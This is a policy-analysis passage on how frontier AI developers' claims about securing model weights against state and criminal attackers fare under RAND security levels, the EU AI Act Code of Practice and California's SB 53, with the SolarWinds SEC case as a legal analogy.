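Lisa Thiergart, the lead author of the SL5 draft, has estimated that most leading laboratories are near SL2 to SL3. Her estimate is not the result of an audit, and her project exists to bring developers up to SL5. The companies' claims are fairly consistent with her estimate, since the strongest ones concern criminal attackers. If she is right, a developer that announced SL5 would be claiming to have risen two or three levels, and critics would have good reason to ask how it had done so.

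### The security goal in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattacks. A Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how they can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

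Signatories to the Code must define a security goal that names "the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against". These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect, given what its present and future models can do. An earlier draft asked for at least RAND's SL3, but the final text lets the developer choose the level. Because the goal must cover insiders, a company that copied the scope of ASL-3, which excludes insiders with access to the weights, might not satisfy the Code.

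The Code doesn't name states, but a leading developer would struggle to call state attackers unexpected. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes model weights and training systems as valuable targets for attackers "including well-resourced state actors". A developer could still limit its goal to standard state operations and exclude top-priority ones, if it could defend that choice.

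An untested claim of resistance to OC5 would probably not breach the Code by itself. Signatories have to put in place measures that meet their security goal and check them, for example through outside reviews and red-teaming, but they don't have to test them against every attacker they name. A developer would have difficulty if the European Commission asked why its measures were sufficient. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that names OC5 has to justify a goal that RAND's experts couldn't agree was achievable. The Code therefore gives developers a reason to name only weaker attackers, since they would then have much less to prove.

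### False and misleading statements under SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't prescribe a security level either. It requires developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification. The law also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages that risk, and it bars these large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

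SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Stealing a model's weights is not itself such an incident, but protecting them is part of managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic says in its policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and addresses the statutory definition in separate documents. That may affect which document counts as its framework under the law. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk is broader, and would probably also apply to security claims in the policy and the roadmap.

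An untested claim could breach SB 53, but the lack of testing would not be enough by itself, because the law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. In the earlier example, whether the claim was true depended on how easily a state could recruit employees. A developer that published its assumption about recruitment alongside the claim would have a good defence even if the assumption later proved wrong. Its defence would be weaker if it had announced only that "our weights are safe from any state", especially if its own staff had told it that the answer depended on a guess.

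Proving the outright claim false would still be difficult without a known theft. A claim about controls is legally riskier in this respect because an investigator can look for the controls. After the SolarWinds attack, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the company of defrauding investors. In July 2024, a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including complaints about general assurances that the company took security seriously. He let the Commission pursue its claim about a statement on the company's website describing specific access controls and password rules that the company allegedly didn't follow. The Commission dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. The case concerned federal securities law, but a court applying SB 53 might also find a specific false statement easier to judge than a vague one.

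The rules on reporting thefts also affect whether the public can learn that a claim was false. SB 53 requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. A June legislative proposal from Anthropic (2026) would count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Signatories of the EU Code must already report the theft of a model's weights, generally within five days of learning about it. All of these rules depend on the developer noticing the theft.
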